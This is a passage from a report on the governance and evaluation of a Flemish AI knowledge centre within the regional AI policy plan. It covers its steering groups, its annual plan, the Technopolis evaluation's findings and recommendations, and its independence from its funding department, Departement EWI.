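The centre probably has more practical contact with the rest of the plan through the implementation working group, which includes government officials, intermediary organisations, universities, university colleges, and representatives of the centre and VAIA. EWI says in one account that the group meets about every two months, and in another that it meets at least four times a year. The research programme has its own working group. The centre is not listed as a member, but the programme's coordinator also attends the implementation group.

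### The centre's own steering group and annual plan

In its December 2022 evaluation plan, Departement EWI wrote that most of the supporting measures, including the centre, VAIA and amai!, had their own steering groups, with "the relevant actors" represented. It did not name these actors or describe the groups' powers, and it is unclear how often the centre's group meets.

Van der Graaf and colleagues found largely the same parties in the steering groups of the centre and VAIA as in the AI Steering Group, which is the best clue to the membership of the centre's group. By "parties" they probably mean organisations, so the individuals may well differ. If the overlap was as large as they suggest, employers' organisations and universities probably had seats in the centre's group too. Civil society organisations may also have had seats, since the overlap was not complete.

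The centre works from an annual plan, which CPDP describes as a focused selection from the centre's activities, adapted to the current needs of society and policymakers. These activities range from monitoring Flemish, Belgian and European policy to building networks and following public attitudes to AI. The coordinators presumably draft the plan with the three research groups, which supply the staff.

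It is unknown who approves the plan. The centre's steering group would be the obvious body, but the department may also have a say. Departement EWI's rules for evaluating policy, *Evaluatie van beleid en beleidsinstrumenten* (2023), assign the yearly check on the content and finances of what it funds to the responsible policy officials. This check could only confirm that the centre did the work and spent the money properly. Approving the plan in advance would give the department much more influence, because it could keep a subject off the centre's agenda.

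According to EWI's description of the AI plan's governance, the research programme has an international scientific advisory board. Every year the board judges the quality of the research, the choice of research problems and the potential for impact in Flanders and abroad. The description includes no separate advisory board for the centre, and no equivalent is known.

### An evaluation centred on research

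EWI planned from the start to focus the evaluation on the research strand, which had progressed furthest. On 1 March 2022, the department's evaluation cell presented this plan to the AI Steering Group. Its members preferred a broader evaluation because the international advisory board already reviewed the research every year.

As a compromise, research remained the starting point, but the evaluators would also look at the other two strands as parts of the same system and ask whether a three-strand plan had been the right choice. For the supporting measures, they would examine how each initiative was connected to the plan and had contributed to it, but would not evaluate the initiatives individually.

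Departement EWI gave two reasons for this limit. Some of the initiatives were still starting up. More mature ones, of which it named the centre as an example, already had a separate external evaluation planned, and the department did not want to anticipate the outcome. It is unclear whether the centre's evaluation took place. If it did not, the few findings by Technopolis may be the only outside assessment the centre has had.

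EWI also planned a much more thorough evaluation for the research programme than for the Knowledge Centre. The programme's coordinators had to write a self-evaluation and a draft plan for 2024–2028. A panel of international experts was to question them during a two-day visit in June 2023, and ECOOM, the Flemish centre for monitoring research, was to analyse the programme's publications. The coordinators also had a week to check the draft report for factual errors. EWI's plan gave the Knowledge Centre no comparable role.

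### Progress without measured effects

Van der Graaf and colleagues concluded that the centre, VAIA and amai! had made progress towards the goals of the supporting measures, and their interviewees were positive about all three. They could not tell how much the initiatives had improved citizens' awareness or professionals' knowledge of AI, because measuring this was outside the evaluation's scope.

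That is fairly weak evidence that the centre works. It is unclear how many interviewees had used its guidance, or whether some came from organisations that help run it. The evaluators also considered the plan's goals so broad that they were relatively easy to reach. For instance, the goal of giving companies "an impulse" to adopt AI does not commit anyone to a particular result.

The lack of targets affected the whole plan, but the supporting measures seem to have been even harder to evaluate than the other strands. EWI's December 2022 description lists indicators for research, such as publications, doctorates and patents, and for VLAIO's work, such as the number of companies reached, but none for the supporting measures. The centre's yearly survey of citizens does not make up for this, because many things besides the centre influence whether people trust AI.

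The evaluators also found little interaction between the supporting measures and the other strands. The centre and VAIA worked with researchers when they needed to. VAIA's doctoral school had the closest ties to the research programme, because some people were involved in both. Otherwise, people from the different strands met mainly through steering groups, working groups and events. The evaluators attributed the limited interaction to the plan's design, in which each strand had its own organisations, funding arrangements and goals, rather than to any failing by the centre.

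The weak connection with VLAIO's strand may be the greater loss for the centre. Companies that VLAIO advises on introducing AI are likely to have legal and ethical questions at that point, and routinely referring them to the centre could have given its guidelines a much larger audience.

Van der Graaf and colleagues thought the governance structure looked heavy. They considered it inefficient to have largely the same parties in the AI Steering Group and in separate groups for the centre and VAIA, but found no sign that the governance was ineffective. The department had already suggested in its own evaluation plan that the separate groups could come under scrutiny.

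Still, a separate group may be useful, because the AI Steering Group has to discuss the whole plan in four meetings a year and would probably have little time for an initiative as small as the centre. The centre's own group may use its meetings for closer supervision, but that is impossible to judge without knowing what it discusses.

### The advice and its follow-up

The evaluators advised EWI to set measurable goals for each strand, supported by a few indicators with a target for each. They also wanted one or two indicators for the whole plan, to which every strand would contribute. Their example was the percentage of companies that use at least one AI technology, as measured by the AI barometer.

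This example would be a poor measure for the centre. A company that learns from the centre that its recruitment software is likely to discriminate may decide not to use it, which would lower the score even though the centre had done its job. Another of the evaluators' examples, the number of companies or organisations referred to one of the strands, fits better because it would reward the strands for working together and doesn't depend on more AI always being the right outcome.

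The evaluators recommended considering a simpler governance structure eventually, particularly for the supporting measures, where steering groups overlapped. They did not specify which groups should be removed. They wanted to keep the AI Steering Group but replace members who were often absent, without replacing so many at once that continuity suffered. They suggested that EWI itself could monitor the new targets.

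They also proposed a shared identity for the plan and a single entry point where companies, public bodies, civil society organisations and citizens could send their questions. The entry point would forward each question to the right part of the plan or to partners such as Agoria and Voka. Someone could then ask about the AI Act without knowing that the centre exists.

Van der Graaf and colleagues recommended a five-year grant for the research programme, with a review in the third year that would partly determine funding for the last two. This would end the yearly round of applications and give young researchers more job security. The evaluators did not propose longer funding for the centre, although both arguments could apply to it too if it also depends on yearly grant decisions.

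In the longer term, they expected the AI plan to merge into general policy on digitalisation and innovation. The government would then have to decide where to put the centre, which had been part of the AI plan.

The department kept funding the centre in 2024 and 2025, which is consistent with the advice to continue, although it might have done so anyway. It is unclear whether, by 2026, the government had also set measurable goals for the centre, merged any steering groups or created the single entry point, as recommended.

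Under its communication rules, Departement EWI keeps final evaluation reports confidential until the decision on the future of the evaluated programme is complete. The management summary of the Technopolis report is public, so the government may have made a decision about the plan before releasing the summary. This evidence is indirect, and the department may treat a summary less strictly than a full report. Any decision could also have been simply to continue the plan.

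### Independence from the funder

EWI paid for the centre, received policy advice from it, helped lead the AI Steering Group and commissioned the evaluation. It therefore had an interest in a finding that its money was well spent, and it took several precautions against influencing the evaluation.

Since late 2006 the department has had an evaluation cell that takes no part in the programmes it evaluates. According to Departement EWI, whoever carries out an evaluation is responsible for the conclusions, and no other party may interfere with them. The cell and the steering group may question conclusions that rest on incorrect data, and factual errors must be corrected. This version of the rules dates from November 2023, two months after Technopolis finished. However, the department had been developing the rules since 2008, and its December 2022 plan already contained the procedure for correcting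 errors. Outside parties also carried out all 40 evaluations and studies that the department lists for 2021–2023.

The evaluators criticised choices for which the government and the department were responsible, such as the vague goals and the poor connections between the strands. Their report does not read as if it was written to please the client, although its advice to continue the plan must have been welcome.

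The precautions protect the evaluation's conclusions better than they protect its choice of questions. The evaluation cell prepared the evaluation with the officials who managed the AI plan, and its rules require the minister's final approval for such preparatory plans. Only officials from EWI and VLAIO sat on the steering group, with a representative of the minister as an observer. This group approved the interview lists, expert panels and draft reports. Nobody from outside the government had a vote on whether to examine the centre more closely.

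Within the department, evaluation and policy work were also less separate for AI than the general rules suggest. The evaluation cell belongs to the Strategy and Coordination division. Two other divisions do most of EWI's policy work, but some officials responsible for the AI plan worked in the same division as the cell. That does not mean that anyone interfered. The merger did not increase the separation either. In 2025, Departement WEWIS listed both the evaluation cell and the centre's grant among its responsibilities.

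The centre's researchers have some protection if they give the department unwelcome advice. They work for universities, so the department cannot dismiss them, and their research groups have other sources of income. The centre itself, though, seems to depend entirely on its grant. There is no evidence that the department has ever changed or blocked the centre's advice, but such pressure would seldom be publicly recorded. Staff who depend on the next grant may also avoid sensitive subjects without being asked.
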